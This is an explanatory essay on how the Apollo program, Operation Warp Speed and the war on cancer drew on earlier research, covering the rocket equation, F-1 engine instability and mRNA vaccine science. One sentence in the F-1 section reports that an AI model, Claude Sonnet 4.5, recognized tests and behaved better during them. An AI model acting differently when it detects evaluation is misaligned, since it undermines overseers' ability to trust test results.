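A rocket gains speed by throwing mass out behind it. Leaving aside gravity and air resistance, the gain depends on how fast the exhaust leaves and how much of the starting mass the engine burns. The rocket equation, which follows from Newton's laws in a few lines, is

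Δv = vₑ × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the gain in speed, vₑ is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ and m₁ are the rocket's mass before and after the burn, and ln is the natural logarithm.

A spacecraft in low Earth orbit moves at about 7.8 kilometers per second and needs about 10.9 to coast to the Moon, so it has to gain 3.1. An engine burning hydrogen and oxygen has an exhaust speed of about 4.1 kilometers per second. Dividing 3.1 by 4.1 gives 0.76, and *e* to the power of 0.76 is about 2.1. The rocket must therefore have 2.1 times as much mass before the burn as after it, so slightly more than half of its starting mass in orbit has to be propellant.

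The choice of fuel makes a large difference. Performance figures in *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines* (Oefelein and Yang, 1993) imply an exhaust speed of about 3.0 kilometers per second at high altitude for Apollo's big kerosene engine. With that engine, the same step would need a mass ratio of 2.8.

Braking into lunar orbit, landing and taking off again each have their own ratio, and the ratios multiply, so every extra kilogram taken down to the Moon's surface and back up adds many kilograms on the launch pad. In 1960 William Michael, an engineer at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia, concluded that a crew could save weight by leaving the fuel and heat shield for the trip home in orbit around the Moon and collecting them on the way back. According to *Enchanted Rendezvous*, a NASA history, the calculation wasn't difficult, and Michael's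 figures implied that this would save half or more of the mission's total weight.

Michael and his colleagues had trained as aeronautical engineers, and he recalled that they "didn't know a thing about orbital mechanics". The only relevant book he could find in Langley's library was a 1914 textbook on celestial mechanics by the astrophysicist Forrest Moulton. The group taught themselves from it and were soon calculating paths to the Moon with slide rules and early computers. This is about the best evidence for calling the science settled. Astronomers had worked out the theory to understand how planets and moons move, and engineers could learn it decades later from a single book.

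Yuri Kondratyuk in Russia in 1916 and H. E. Ross in Britain in 1948 had already described leaving part of the spacecraft in lunar orbit. The Langley engineers have always maintained that they hadn't heard of either. If so, Apollo didn't rely on this earlier work, since Michael needed only the textbook and some arithmetic to arrive at the same idea.

### What the armed services had already paid for

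Engineers can use the rocket equation to calculate how much propellant to carry, but they need other knowledge to build an engine that can burn it. NASA got most of that knowledge from military programs.

| Item | Original purpose | Who first paid | Part in Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-2 rocket | Bombarding cities | German army | Trained the team that later designed the Saturn rockets |
| Redstone missile | Carrying warheads a few hundred kilometers | U.S. Army | Launched the first American into space |
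| Atlas missile | Carrying warheads between continents | U.S. Air Force | Launched the first Americans into orbit |
| Blunt-body research | Getting warheads through the atmosphere intact | National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, NASA's predecessor | Gave the crew's capsule its shape |
| F-1 engine | Powering very large future rockets | U.S. Air Force | Five of them lifted the Saturn V, the Moon rocket |
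| Saturn I rocket | Launching heavy payloads | Defense Department | Served as a step toward the Saturn V |

The V-2 mattered to Apollo mostly because building it gave Wernher von Braun's team practical experience they could not have gotten from textbooks. Von Braun led the rocket's development in wartime Germany, then built missiles for the U.S. Army, and by 1961 ran the NASA center responsible for the Saturn rockets.

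Research on re-entry began with long-range warheads, which come back into the atmosphere so fast that air friction can melt them. Most designers assumed a warhead should have a sharp point to cut through the air. In 1951 H. Julian Allen, a researcher at the Ames laboratory in California, suggested that the right shape might be closer to a Civil War cannonball. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *How the Spaceship Got Its Shape*, a blunt object creates a thick shock wave that stands off from its surface and keeps most of the heat away.

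Allen and a younger colleague, Al Eggers, then worked out the mathematics. In *A Study of the Motion and Aerodynamic Heating of Missiles*, Allen and Eggers (1953) simplified the problem by treating the missile's path as a straight line, because at such speeds drag is far stronger than gravity. They were surprised to find that the greatest deceleration doesn't depend on the missile's physical characteristics. The result applies to any object falling into an atmosphere, and they found it because the government needed to deliver warheads. The work also drew on some knowledge from astronomy. According to a National Academies Press tribute, Allen studied the flight of meteorites and built equipment to compare them with laboratory models.

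Work on the two largest items began well before Kennedy's speech. *Concept to Challenge*, another NASA history, lists the F-1 engine among the projects the new agency took over from the armed services. Engineers had been working on it since the mid-1950s. When Kennedy spoke, NASA was already developing the Saturn I, whose first stage clustered eight smaller engines.

Not all of this work had a firm military use. Logsdon recounts in *Project Apollo* that Richard Neustadt, a Harvard professor advising Kennedy before the inauguration, thought the Saturn rockets were necessary "only in order to put a man on the moon" before the Russians, though he did support the F-1. Still, the people who paid for the work in the table wanted large rockets, missiles and warheads, and very little of it was undirected research.

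### The advice Kennedy received

NASA had studied whether it was ready for a Moon landing before it was asked to speed up its work. On February 7, 1961, a small group led by George Low, who was in charge of human spaceflight at NASA headquarters, concluded that "no invention or breakthrough is believed to be required" to make a landing feasible. The group expected a landing between 1968 and 1971, at a cost of about $7 billion. Its report appears in NASA's document collection *Project Apollo*.

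Low was not neutral, since he had lobbied for a landing since 1959, but more skeptical reviewers also treated one as possible. In December 1960, a panel of scientists advising President Eisenhower doubted that a landing was worth doing and disagreed with Low's group about the cost and date. The panel estimated that a landing would cost $26 billion to $38 billion, on top of $8 billion for earlier flights, and thought it would have to wait until after 1975.

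On April 12, 1961, the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth. Eight days later, in *Memorandum for Vice President*, Kennedy (1961) asked Lyndon Johnson whether the United States could beat the Soviets with a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon or a landing on it. He also asked whether there was any other program "which promises dramatic results in which we could win", and about cost, working hours and types of rocket fuel, but none of his questions was about science.

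Von Braun replied on April 29 in *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States* (von Braun, 1961), which assessed each option. The Soviets already had a rocket that could launch a small space laboratory, so the United States would probably lose that race. The United States had a "sporting chance" of being first to send a crew around the Moon. It had "an excellent chance" of being first to land one, because landing a crew and bringing it back would take a rocket about ten times as powerful as the best Soviet one, and probably neither country had anything like it. With "an all-out crash program", he thought the United States could land a crew in 1967 or 1968.

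Von Braun therefore recommended the landing partly because it was so hard, since an easier goal would have favored the country that was ahead. This only made sense if the difficulty lay in building something bigger, which the United States could pay for, and von Braun was confident that it did. Johnson (1961) had been slightly more hopeful the day before. In *Evaluation of Space Program*, he told Kennedy that the country could "conceivably" be first by 1966 or 1967.

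They were right that a landing was possible and only a little too optimistic about the date. Low's cost estimate was much too small, like the early estimates for the atomic bomb. NASA's leaders quickly gave far higher figures, and Hugh Dryden, the agency's deputy head, told Kennedy that catching up with the Soviets might take an effort like the Manhattan Project and cost as much as $40 billion.

They were also wrong about how to get there. Low's report described two routes. One was to launch six or seven Saturn rockets and assemble and refuel a spacecraft in Earth orbit. The other was to build an enormous rocket called Nova and fly directly. According to *Contending Modes*, a study a year earlier by the Army's missile agency, where von Braun's team then worked, also found that only these two methods seemed feasible. In 1962 NASA chose the method that Michael and others had worked out, in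 which a small lander would meet its mother ship in orbit around the Moon. Experts could correctly judge that a landing was within reach and still overlook the method NASA would use.

### What nobody knew in 1961

Low's report called the effects of weightlessness and radiation the two most serious open questions. It also said that engineers would need to know more about the Moon's surface before they could design a landing system.

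If astronauts couldn't function without gravity for several days, the spacecraft would need artificial gravity, which would change its whole design. Gagarin's single orbit was too short to show whether they could. NASA found out by sending people up for longer, and by the mid-1960s two astronauts in its Gemini program had spent two weeks in orbit.

Apollo astronauts would face three kinds of radiation. They would cross the belts of trapped particles around the Earth quickly enough for light shielding to protect them. Cosmic rays were too energetic to block but too sparse to be dangerous on a five-day trip. Large solar flares were the main concern, because shielding against them might be too heavy to carry. Low hoped that astronomers could learn to predict the flares, or at least the quiet periods. NASA never removed this risk entirely, and a severe solar storm struck in August 1972, between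 the last two Apollo flights.

Nobody knew whether the lunar surface would support a lander. Von Braun expected an unmanned Ranger probe to put instruments on the Moon in early 1962, but the first six Rangers failed, and NASA got its first close-up pictures only in 1964. Its Surveyor probes began making soft landings in 1966 and did not sink.

A capsule re-entering the atmosphere from the Moon has about twice the kinetic energy of one returning from Earth orbit, and some theorists predicted that radiation from the hot gas around it would rule out Allen's blunt shape. *Chariots for Apollo*, a NASA history of the spacecraft, reports that experiments by Clarence Syvertson at Ames indicated otherwise. NASA had paid three companies to study designs, but none had proposed simply enlarging the blunt capsule NASA already had, and NASA's designers had to push them toward that option.

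Rendezvous, in which two spacecraft meet in orbit and join up, was fully worked out in theory, but nobody had ever done it. Arthur Vogeley, who led Langley's work on guidance, later said that his group "didn't think it was very complicated". A skeptical visitor compared the lunar version to a midair transfer between airplanes without a parachute. One of Michael's colleagues replied that it was more like leaving a big ship in the harbor, rowing ashore and rowing back. Astronauts practiced the maneuver on the Gemini flights before anyone's life depended on it near the Moon.

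Some of these gaps in knowledge were scientific, but in most cases an unfavorable answer would have made the spacecraft heavier without making the trip impossible. Low's group estimated how many launches would be needed for spacecraft weighing from 8,000 to 16,000 pounds. It also proposed developing both orbital refueling and the Nova rocket, and slowing one down if the other went well, much as General Groves had paid for several ways of producing bomb material. NASA could send a probe or a test flight to answer each question, and could buy a bigger rocket if the spacecraft had to be heavier.

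### The engine that shook itself apart

The F-1 burned about 2.6 metric tons of kerosene and liquid oxygen every second. Both entered through the injector, a metal plate a meter across with small holes that aimed the jets at each other so they broke into a fine spray.

A flame like this can become unstable. If the pressure rises slightly in one part of the chamber, the spray there may burn faster, which raises the pressure further. The disturbance then becomes a wave that spins around the chamber about 500 times a second. In the worst of the early designs, the pressure swings reached four times the normal chamber pressure, enough to wreck an engine.

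Rocketdyne, the company building the F-1, had based the first injectors on those of a much smaller engine. Between January 1959 and May 1960 it ran 44 full-size tests, and 20 of them became unstable with no outside disturbance. According to Oefelein and Yang, who later gathered all the test records, basic research on the problem in the 1950s "was in its infancy". The engineers knew from experience how to shape the chamber, but they had no theory for predicting which injector would be stable.

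After more failures, NASA and Rocketdyne began an all-out effort called Project First in October 1962. They wanted to make the engine stable in time for Apollo and to find out what makes any liquid-fuel engine stable.

The engineers tried to trigger instability themselves rather than wait for it to happen by chance. Within a second of the engine reaching full power, they set off an explosive charge inside it containing less than a gram of powder, which roughly doubled the pressure for an instant. They then measured how long the engine took to settle down. The first three designs kept shaking until the engineers cut off the fuel.

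Progress came from a series of changes to the injector:

- **Baffles.** Metal walls about 7.6 centimeters tall divided the face of the injector into 13 compartments. No injector without baffles ever recovered from a bomb, whatever its pattern of holes.
- **Wider fuel holes.** These slowed the fuel and made larger droplets, which burned farther from the injector. One engine that had never recovered now did so in 0.42 seconds on average, and in 0.2 seconds after the engineers widened the holes again.
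- **A new angle for the fuel jets.** Aiming the jets to meet farther from the plate, with the fuel moving more slowly, cut the average recovery from 183 milliseconds to 27.
- **Oxygen jets turned away from the baffles.** On a later version this cut the recovery time from about 60 milliseconds to less than 13. Oefelein and Yang call it the most important single reason for that version's stability.

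Some fixes created new problems. Wider fuel holes caused irregular pressure surges, which the engineers traced mainly to excess fuel along the chamber wall. Faster oxygen jets caused a mild, steady vibration they called "buzz", which they reduced but never fully explained.

By November 1965 the F-1 engine could reliably recover from combustion instability within the required 45 milliseconds, and in September 1966 it qualified to carry astronauts. Rocketdyne had run about 3,200 full-size tests, some 2,000 of them during Project First. It had tried 14 basic hole patterns and 15 baffle arrangements, which the Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* counts as 210 injector designs. GPS Daily's *Solving combustion instability and saving America's first trips to the Moon* reports that 65 F-1 engines then flew on 13 Saturn V rockets without any instability.

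Engineers fixed the instability well before anyone could fully explain why the fix worked. In 1993, Oefelein and Yang could still offer only hypotheses about exactly how the baffles worked. They judged that this kind of instability remained very hard to predict, and that records of full-scale tests were still a designer's best guide.

Partial theories did guide this trial and error, and the engineers used the bombs to check whether they had succeeded. Experiments at Princeton had shown that burning close to the injector helps to sustain a spinning wave, so the engineers had a reason to push the flame downstream. Project First also paid for smaller research engines, including one that reproduced a thin slice of the F-1's chamber. More than 90 percent of the project's full-size tests went into a single family of designs.

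The method depended on having a good test. The engineers wanted to know whether an engine would recover from a disturbance, and they could disturb a real one on the ground as often as they liked. They also didn't have to worry that the engine would recognize a test and behave better because of it, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

### How far "only engineering" is right

Apollo cost about $25 billion. Half a century later, the essay in Communications of the ACM estimated that a similar share of the American economy would be about $600 billion. The workforce is usually estimated to have peaked at about 400,000 people, most of whom worked for contractors.

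Much of the money went into improving existing technology, as the essay argues. For example, each guidance computer used about 5,000 simple microchips, and NASA's orders helped bring the price of a chip down from about $1,000 to about $20. When two methods would work, NASA tended to choose the better-proven one, even if it cost more. The deadline still did harm. In January 1967 three astronauts died when a fire broke out in their capsule during a ground test, and the flight controller Gene Kranz told his team afterward that they had been "too gung-ho about the schedule".

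Apollo was "only engineering" in the sense that it needed no new law of nature and didn't depend on a discovery that might never have been made. This is also the main difference between Apollo and the later attempt to cure cancer on the same model. But combustion science was still incomplete, and the engineers managed without a complete theory because they had a physical engine, a clear standard for success and enough money for thousands of tests.

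Apollo gives only limited support to Vannevar Bush's view that crash programs depend on basic research. Celestial mechanics fits that view well, as do the chemistry and physics that underlie any rocket. But the knowledge that was scarce in 1961, and that NASA would have struggled to produce by its deadline, came mostly from people working toward practical goals.

The F-1 engine gives a rough idea of how much that head start helped. It took seven years and eight months to go from its first full-size injector tests to approval for crewed flight. If those tests had begun on the day of Kennedy's speech and gone at the same pace, the engine would have been approved in January 1969, more than a year after the Saturn V first flew and only six months before the landing. More money in the early years might have saved some time, but from late 1962 the engineers were already working as hard as they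 could.

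## What did Operation Warp Speed inherit from earlier research?

The U.S. government launched Operation Warp Speed on May 15, 2020, aiming for 300 million doses of a safe and effective COVID-19 vaccine, with the first doses ready by January 2021. Developing a vaccine usually takes ten years or more. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the first COVID-19 vaccine on December 11, 2020, less than seven months after the launch.

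The designers of Operation Warp Speed modeled it on the Manhattan Project, as one of them confirmed to D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues (2025) for *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*. Like the Manhattan Project, it was led by a scientist and a general. The scientist was Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, and the general was Gustave Perna. But Warp Speed started much closer to its goal. The biotechnology company Moderna had already been testing its vaccine on volunteers for two months when the program began, whereas nobody had yet produced a chain reaction when Groves took over the bomb project.

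### How an mRNA vaccine works

Many older vaccines contain a killed or weakened virus, whereas a messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccine contains instructions for making one part of a virus. Cells build proteins by reading mRNA, a short-lived molecule that carries copies of genetic instructions from DNA. The mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 contain synthetic mRNA for the spike, the protein that the coronavirus uses to enter cells. For a short time after injection, some of the recipient's cells make the spike, and the immune system learns to recognize it.

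mRNA is a large molecule with a negative charge, so it can't cross a cell's outer membrane by itself. Manufacturers therefore wrap it in lipid nanoparticles, tiny balls of fatty molecules that carry it inside. Cells also tend to treat synthetic mRNA as a sign of infection and respond with inflammation. Chemists can avoid most of this by replacing one of mRNA's four building blocks, or nucleosides, with a slightly modified version. Finally, the spike changes shape when it fuses with a cell. The immune system gets a better target if it sees the earlier shape, so vaccine designers alter the protein to hold it there.

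Once a company has solved these problems, it can reuse most of the solution for a new virus. It needs a new genetic sequence, but it can make and package the mRNA in much the same way. Makers of conventional vaccines have to grow and purify a new virus or protein each time. *An Overview of the Use of Nanoparticles in Vaccine Development* reports that Moderna designed its vaccine a couple of days after Chinese scientists published the coronavirus's sequence.

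### What was ready in January 2020

| Piece | Why people did the work | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of mRNA (1960–61) | Undirected: to learn how genes direct cells | Research institutions in Britain, France and the United States, with some government support |
| Modified nucleosides (2005) | Mission-directed: to make mRNA usable in medicine | U.S. government and an AIDS charity |
| Lipid nanoparticles | Mission-directed: to carry drugs into cells | Canadian government, among others |
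| Stabilized spike protein | Mission-directed: to make vaccines against respiratory viruses | U.S. government |
| Viral vectors | Mission-directed: gene therapy, then vaccines for HIV and other diseases | Governments and drug companies |
| Trial networks | Mission-directed: to test HIV vaccines | Mostly governments |

The discovery of mRNA is the best case for undirected research. The Manhattan Institute's *Covid-19 Vaccines*, by Mills and Mills, describes how the French biologist François Jacob was telling colleagues in Cambridge about a short-lived molecule called "X" on Good Friday in 1960. Francis Crick and Sydney Brenner jumped up shouting when they realized they had been studying the same thing. None of them was trying to make a medicine, but every mRNA vaccine uses their discovery. As with Maxwell's radio waves, no program could have ordered it in advance.

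The later research was done mostly by people with medical goals. In the 1990s the biochemist Katalin Karikó was looking for medical uses for mRNA at the University of Pennsylvania. Few colleagues thought this promising, and the university demoted her after years of setbacks. In 2005 she and Drew Weissman found that modified nucleosides prevented the inflammation. Weissman had long received grants from the AIDS charity amfAR, according to Johnston and Laurence's *HIV Research*, which amfAR published.

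The table lists this work as mission-directed because it had a medical purpose, but that purpose was largely Karikó's own. Her university judged her research by its results and nearly lost that research. An official choosing the most promising routes to a vaccine in 1995 would probably have left out mRNA.

Lipid nanoparticles grew out of liposomes, fatty bubbles discovered in the 1960s. Pieter Cullis and colleagues at the University of British Columbia developed them into a way of delivering drugs, with substantial Canadian government funding. Before the pandemic, the FDA had approved one medicine that used lipid nanoparticles. It was Onpattro, a treatment for a rare hereditary disease (*The Future of Tissue-Targeted Lipid Nanoparticle-Mediated Nucleic Acid Delivery*).

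Research that led to the stabilized spike began with a failed vaccine for a different virus, respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections in infants. When researchers tested the vaccine in 1966, it made later infections worse. Barney Graham spent decades on the problem, first at Vanderbilt University and then at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the U.S. government's medical research agency. In 2013 researchers identified the shape of a key RSV protein before it fuses with a cell, which proved a better target than the later shape. They found the equivalent shape for a human coronavirus in 2016, and for the new virus's spike within weeks of the outbreak. IAVI (2021), a nonprofit that works on AIDS vaccines, credits Graham with overseeing the spike's design and working with Moderna on the vaccine.

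A viral vector is a harmless virus that carries a gene from a dangerous one into the body. The approach came out of gene therapy research in the 1990s. Companies and governments then tried it against HIV, without success, and against Ebola and MERS, a deadly relative of COVID-19. Before Warp Speed, researchers had tested two MERS vaccines of this kind in small human trials. The drug company Janssen used the same cold virus in its Warp Speed vaccine as in its HIV trials.

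Harris (2021), in *The Repeated Setbacks of HIV Vaccine Development Laid the Groundwork*, argues that HIV research deserves most of the credit. In a later revision, he counted 143 COVID-19 vaccines that had reached human trials by February 2022 and found that 83 percent used technologies with a forerunner in HIV vaccine research. Some critics credit work on SARS, MERS and Ebola instead, but Harris replies that those researchers drew on the same knowledge. His count shows that the technologies were shared, but does not show that HIV research produced them. The largest group he counted, vaccines made from a purified viral protein, uses an approach that emerged with the biotechnology industry in the 1980s.

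Operation Warp Speed also inherited working organizations from HIV research. AVAC's *Can Unprecedented Success in COVID Vaccine Development Boost Prospects* says that HIV trial sites and funding networks sped up the COVID-19 trials, and that community advocates helped enroll volunteers. AVAC campaigns for HIV prevention, so it has a reason to stress this contribution, but a trial with tens of thousands of people does need clinics and staff that nobody can assemble in a few weeks.

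The companies also had experience with vaccines for other diseases. Moderna had tested an mRNA influenza vaccine in people in 2015 and was working on one for Zika with U.S. government money. The German company BioNTech had been working with the American drug company Pfizer on influenza since 2018. Okuyama (2022), in *Nurturing Deep Tech to Solve Social Problems*, compared BioNTech and Moderna with a Japanese company that failed to produce an mRNA vaccine quickly, and concluded that the two succeeded because of years of research and trials on other diseases. The comparison can't rule out other explanations because it includes only one company that failed, and Okuyama also gives some credit to government support.

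### What the earlier research cost

Published estimates of the public money behind these pieces differ by a factor of about 50, largely because they count different things.

Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023), in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines*, used the narrowest definition. They identified 205 researchers behind the main inventions, searched for their papers and traced the NIH grants that supported those papers. They kept only the 34 grants whose descriptions were directly relevant, then added military and emergency-preparedness funding. Kiszewski, Galkina Cleary and colleagues (2021), in *NIH funding for vaccine readiness before the COVID-19 pandemic*, started from published papers on ten vaccine technologies and added up the costs of the NIH projects that supported those papers.

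| Source | Estimate | Whose money | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lalani and colleagues | $337 million | U.S. government, 1985–2019 | Research and development directly tied to mRNA COVID-19 vaccines |
| Kiszewski and colleagues | $943 million | NIH, 2000–2019 | Projects behind papers on mRNA vaccines |
| Kiszewski and colleagues | $17.2 billion | NIH, 2000–2019 | Projects behind papers on any of ten vaccine technologies |
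| Harris | $15.3 billion | All funders, about 80 percent public, 2000–2019 | Research and development on HIV vaccines |

The NIH's share of the $337 million was $116 million, so even for mRNA the two estimates of NIH spending differ by a factor of eight. The smaller figure is almost certainly too low, as Lalani and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded another $5.9 billion in grants as only indirectly related, along with funding from companies, charities and other governments. The $17.2 billion looks high, because *The allocation of US$105 billion in global funding from G20 countries* found that G20 funders gave only $16 billion for vaccine research on all infectious diseases between 2000 and 2017.

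None of these estimates goes back far enough to include the discovery of mRNA, so they can't show how much the vaccines owed to undirected research. For the later work, Kiszewski and colleagues found that just 8.9 percent of the $17.2 billion went to projects that scientists had proposed on their own initiative. Most of the rest went to research centers and to programs that the government had started or ran itself. For most new drugs, scientists' own proposals account for most of the funding. But the researchers searched only for papers about vaccines, so they would have missed useful biology research that didn't mention vaccines.

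Funders with a practical goal also lost interest quickly. NIH spending on coronavirus vaccine research peaked in 2005, after the SARS outbreak, and fell until 2013. It peaked again in 2015, after the MERS outbreak, then dropped sharply, even though the World Health Organization listed coronaviruses as a pandemic threat in 2016.

### What the program added

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 11, 2020 | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genetic sequence |
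| March 16 | The first volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine |
| May 15 | The U.S. government launches Operation Warp Speed |
| December 11 | The FDA authorizes the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine |
| December 18 | The FDA authorizes Moderna's vaccine |

The whole process took 11 months, and Operation Warp Speed was in place for the last seven. It backed six vaccines, two of each type: mRNA (Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech), viral vector (Janssen and AstraZeneca) and purified protein (Novavax, and Sanofi with GlaxoSmithKline).

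Spreading the money across types mattered because vaccines of the same type can fail for the same reason. D’Souza and colleagues illustrate this with other economists' estimates for 20 vaccines under development at the time. The four most promising each had a 28.8 percent chance of success. If their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would work would be

1 − (1 − 0.288)⁴ = 74.3 percent

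But three of the four used killed virus, and if that approach didn't suit COVID-19, all three would fail. Allowing for this reduces the figure to 63.1 percent. Replacing one of the three with an mRNA vaccine raises it to 65.8 percent, even though the mRNA vaccine had only a 21.6 percent chance of succeeding by itself. Some experts put its chances near zero, since no regulator had ever licensed an mRNA vaccine.

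The program covered many of the companies' costs in advance and promised to buy doses if the FDA authorized them. D'Souza and colleagues show why a purchase promise alone would have been expensive. Suppose one company has a 50 percent chance of success, another has a 10 percent chance, and each must spend $1 billion to try. The second will take part only if success pays at least $10 billion. If the government offers both companies $10 billion for success, it will pay $6 billion on average, but it could cover both companies' costs for $2 billion. A company paid in advance may not try very hard, however, so the program used both methods.

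Operation Warp Speed also paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, much as Groves had built plants before the research was complete. Companies normally wait, because a factory for a failed vaccine may be worthless. D'Souza and colleagues cite one estimate that getting this capacity three months sooner was worth $390 billion to the United States. Even so, production was the weak point. Pfizer and Moderna had each agreed to deliver 200 million doses by March 2021, but by the end of January Americans had received only 63 million in total.

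To speed up the trials, the program prepared the sites early and agreed with the FDA on common standards of success. The FDA let companies overlap stages that they normally complete in order. The final trials were still very large. *Modification of Lipid-Based Nanoparticles* gives these results:

| Vaccine | People in the trial | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | 43,548 | 95 percent |
| Moderna | 30,420 | 94.1 percent |

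An efficacy of 95 percent means that vaccinated people fell ill at one-twentieth of the rate of people who received a placebo.

Operation Warp Speed officially cost $18 billion, though some of the officials involved put it at $26 billion to $30 billion. Both figures are small compared with the cost of the pandemic, which economists expected to be about $26 billion a day for the United States. Most of the program's money went to buying doses. Through March 2022, according to Lalani and colleagues, the government spent $29.2 billion on mRNA vaccines, including doses for other countries, and $2.2 billion on clinical trials. The $337 million spent on earlier research was about 1 percent of the total, but as with the bomb, a part's share of the budget is a poor guide to how hard it was to replace.

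Pfizer's vaccine came first, although Pfizer took no development money from the program. It had a $1.95 billion purchase agreement, according to RealClearPolicy's *Basic Science Helped Us Win World War II* (2021), and the German government gave BioNTech $445 million. Moderna, a much smaller company, relied on the U.S. government for about $1.7 billion in trial costs. Without Warp Speed, an mRNA vaccine would probably still have worked, but fewer Americans would have gotten one in the first months.

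### The vaccines that came late or fell short

Four of the six vaccines eventually won U.S. approval or emergency authorization. Janssen's was one of them, but doctors later used it much less because of rare side effects. AstraZeneca's vaccine was never approved or authorized in the United States, although other countries used it widely. Novavax and Sanofi had good trial results by February 2022 but were still seeking approval, more than a year after Pfizer and Moderna had received authorization. Novavax later received U.S. authorization as well.

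The protein vaccines used the most established technology of the three types and finished last, so a program that backed only the safest-looking type would have been much slower. In a separate analysis of how quickly publications accumulate as a field matures, Kiszewski and colleagues found that mRNA vaccine research had not yet reached the stage usually associated with successful products. The necessary science existed in January 2020, but nobody could be sure it was enough.

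Warp Speed also backed treatments, with less money and looser coordination than it gave vaccines. Its first priority among these was laboratory-made antibodies, which it paid to manufacture before the trials were complete. The virus soon evolved, which made them less effective.

### CureVac and the value of one discovery

The German company CureVac made an mRNA vaccine outside Warp Speed and without modified nucleosides, which offers a rough test of how much Karikó and Weissman's discovery mattered.

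CureVac's founders started the company in 2000 to develop mRNA cancer treatments. In 2013, after receiving U.S. Defense Department money, it began the first human trial of an mRNA vaccine against an infectious disease, rabies. Its COVID-19 vaccine had much in common with its rivals', including lipid nanoparticles and a stabilized spike protein. But in a large 2021 trial, it prevented only about half of COVID-19 cases, and CureVac withdrew its application for European approval.

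The missing modification is an obvious suspect, but the vaccines differed in other ways:

- **Dose.** CureVac used much less mRNA per injection than Pfizer or Moderna. This may itself be a result of the missing modification, since unmodified mRNA causes more inflammation and so limits how much people can tolerate.
- **Variants.** CureVac's trial ran later, when new variants had largely replaced the original virus. The other mRNA vaccines still worked well against several of these variants, so this probably explains only part of the gap.
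- **Design.** Each company had its own way of writing the parts of the mRNA that control how much protein a cell makes.

A fair test would compare the same vaccine with and without the modification, at the same dose and against the same variants. The CureVac result still suggests that the discovery mattered a great deal to the success of mRNA vaccines. It mattered less to whether the United States would have had any vaccine, because the program would still have had Janssen's, and eventually Novavax's, if neither mRNA vaccine had worked well.

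### When to copy the model

D’Souza and colleagues give five conditions for using a program like Warp Speed:

1. The problem is large, and national leaders treat it as a top priority.
2. It is urgent, so that the solution loses much of its value if it comes late.
3. Solving it takes unusual coordination between government agencies and companies.
4. The program has a well-defined technological goal.
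5. Companies wouldn't solve the problem fast enough for the profits alone.

The fourth condition is the one that depends on earlier research. If scientists don't understand a problem well, officials can't specify in advance what a solution has to do, so they can't promise to buy it. "Crash programs can consolidate and apply new science, but they rarely generate it", the economists write. They suggest the best candidates are technologies in the middle of the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (a system in use). Citing the U.S. government's audit office, they place mRNA vaccines at about 6 or 7 just before the pandemic. They also mention an influenza vaccine that a wartime commission developed in under two years, after scientists had been laying the groundwork since the 1930s.

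Alzheimer's disease easily meets the first condition, but D'Souza and colleagues doubt that it meets several of the others. A cure would earn a drug company a fortune without government help. New cases appear at a steady rate, so a year's delay would be harmful but wouldn't let the disease spread out of control. Scientists may also need to do more basic research before companies have a clear target. The economists would still use parts of the model, such as faster trials and public money for neglected approaches.

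Alex Azar, the health secretary who oversaw Warp Speed, puts more weight on the science. In Statecraft's *How to Replicate Operation Warp Speed*, he says the program "was about execution. It wasn't about discovery." Most people recovered from COVID-19, which showed that the immune system could defeat the virus and that a vaccine was probably possible. Alzheimer's researchers still disagree about the cause of the disease, so Azar thinks they aren't ready for a similar program.

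The five conditions are sensible, but they come from economic reasoning and a few well-known programs, most of them successful. To find examples, D'Souza and colleagues asked an AI chatbot for important U.S. government projects with a deadline and a tangible goal, then removed those that didn't fit. They didn't check systematically whether failed programs had lacked the conditions. D'Souza's colleague Christopher Snyder had publicly urged the government in 2020 to spend $70 billion on 15 to 20 vaccines, so he already favored large programs in emergencies.

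Meeting the conditions also doesn't guarantee success. Azar later said that the program had needed a miracle and got one. When he interviewed Slaoui for the job, Slaoui told him that everything would have to go right, without a day's delay.

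## What happened to crash programs that began without enough science?

The Manhattan Project, Apollo and Operation Warp Speed are famous because they succeeded, which makes them poor evidence about what success requires. All three had a deadline, plenty of money and a president's support, but a program that failed could have had these too. All three also began with a large stock of earlier knowledge, but that may be a coincidence unless programs that began with less failed more often.

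Studying only the crash programs that succeeded is what statisticians call selection on the outcome, and the remedy is to study failures as well. The fullest example of a failure is the American war on cancer, whose supporters openly modeled it on the atomic bomb and Moon landing programs.

### The war on cancer

On January 22, 1971, President Nixon asked Congress for more money to find a cure for cancer. Newsweek's *The War on Cancer* reported the next month that he wanted to fight the disease with the "concentrated effort that split the atom and took man to the moon". He signed the National Cancer Act that December.

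The idea of a crash program against cancer came largely from Mary Lasker, a philanthropist who had lobbied for medical research since the 1940s. She and her allies persuaded the Senate to set up a panel of consultants (Rettig, *Cancer Crusade*, 1977). In December 1970 the panel proposed a new agency, separate from the NIH, whose mission would be "the conquest of cancer at the earliest possible time". It also wanted to raise the budget of the National Cancer Institute from $230 million to as much as $1 billion a year by 1976.

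Congress kept the institute inside the NIH but authorized about $1.5 billion for it over three years. The institute had received a little over $2 billion in the previous three decades. By 1977, according to Rettig, the government was spending four times as much on cancer research as before the act. But $1 billion a year for cancer research was still well below what the government had spent on Apollo in the program's busiest years.

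The optimists had some evidence. In 1930 fewer than one in five cancer patients lived five years after treatment, and by the late 1950s one in three did. Newsweek reported that drugs put nine out of ten children with acute leukemia into remission, and that half were alive after five years. Frank Rauscher, a senior virologist at the institute, told the magazine that cutting cancer mortality by a third by 1980 and by two-thirds by 2000 was a "very real" target.

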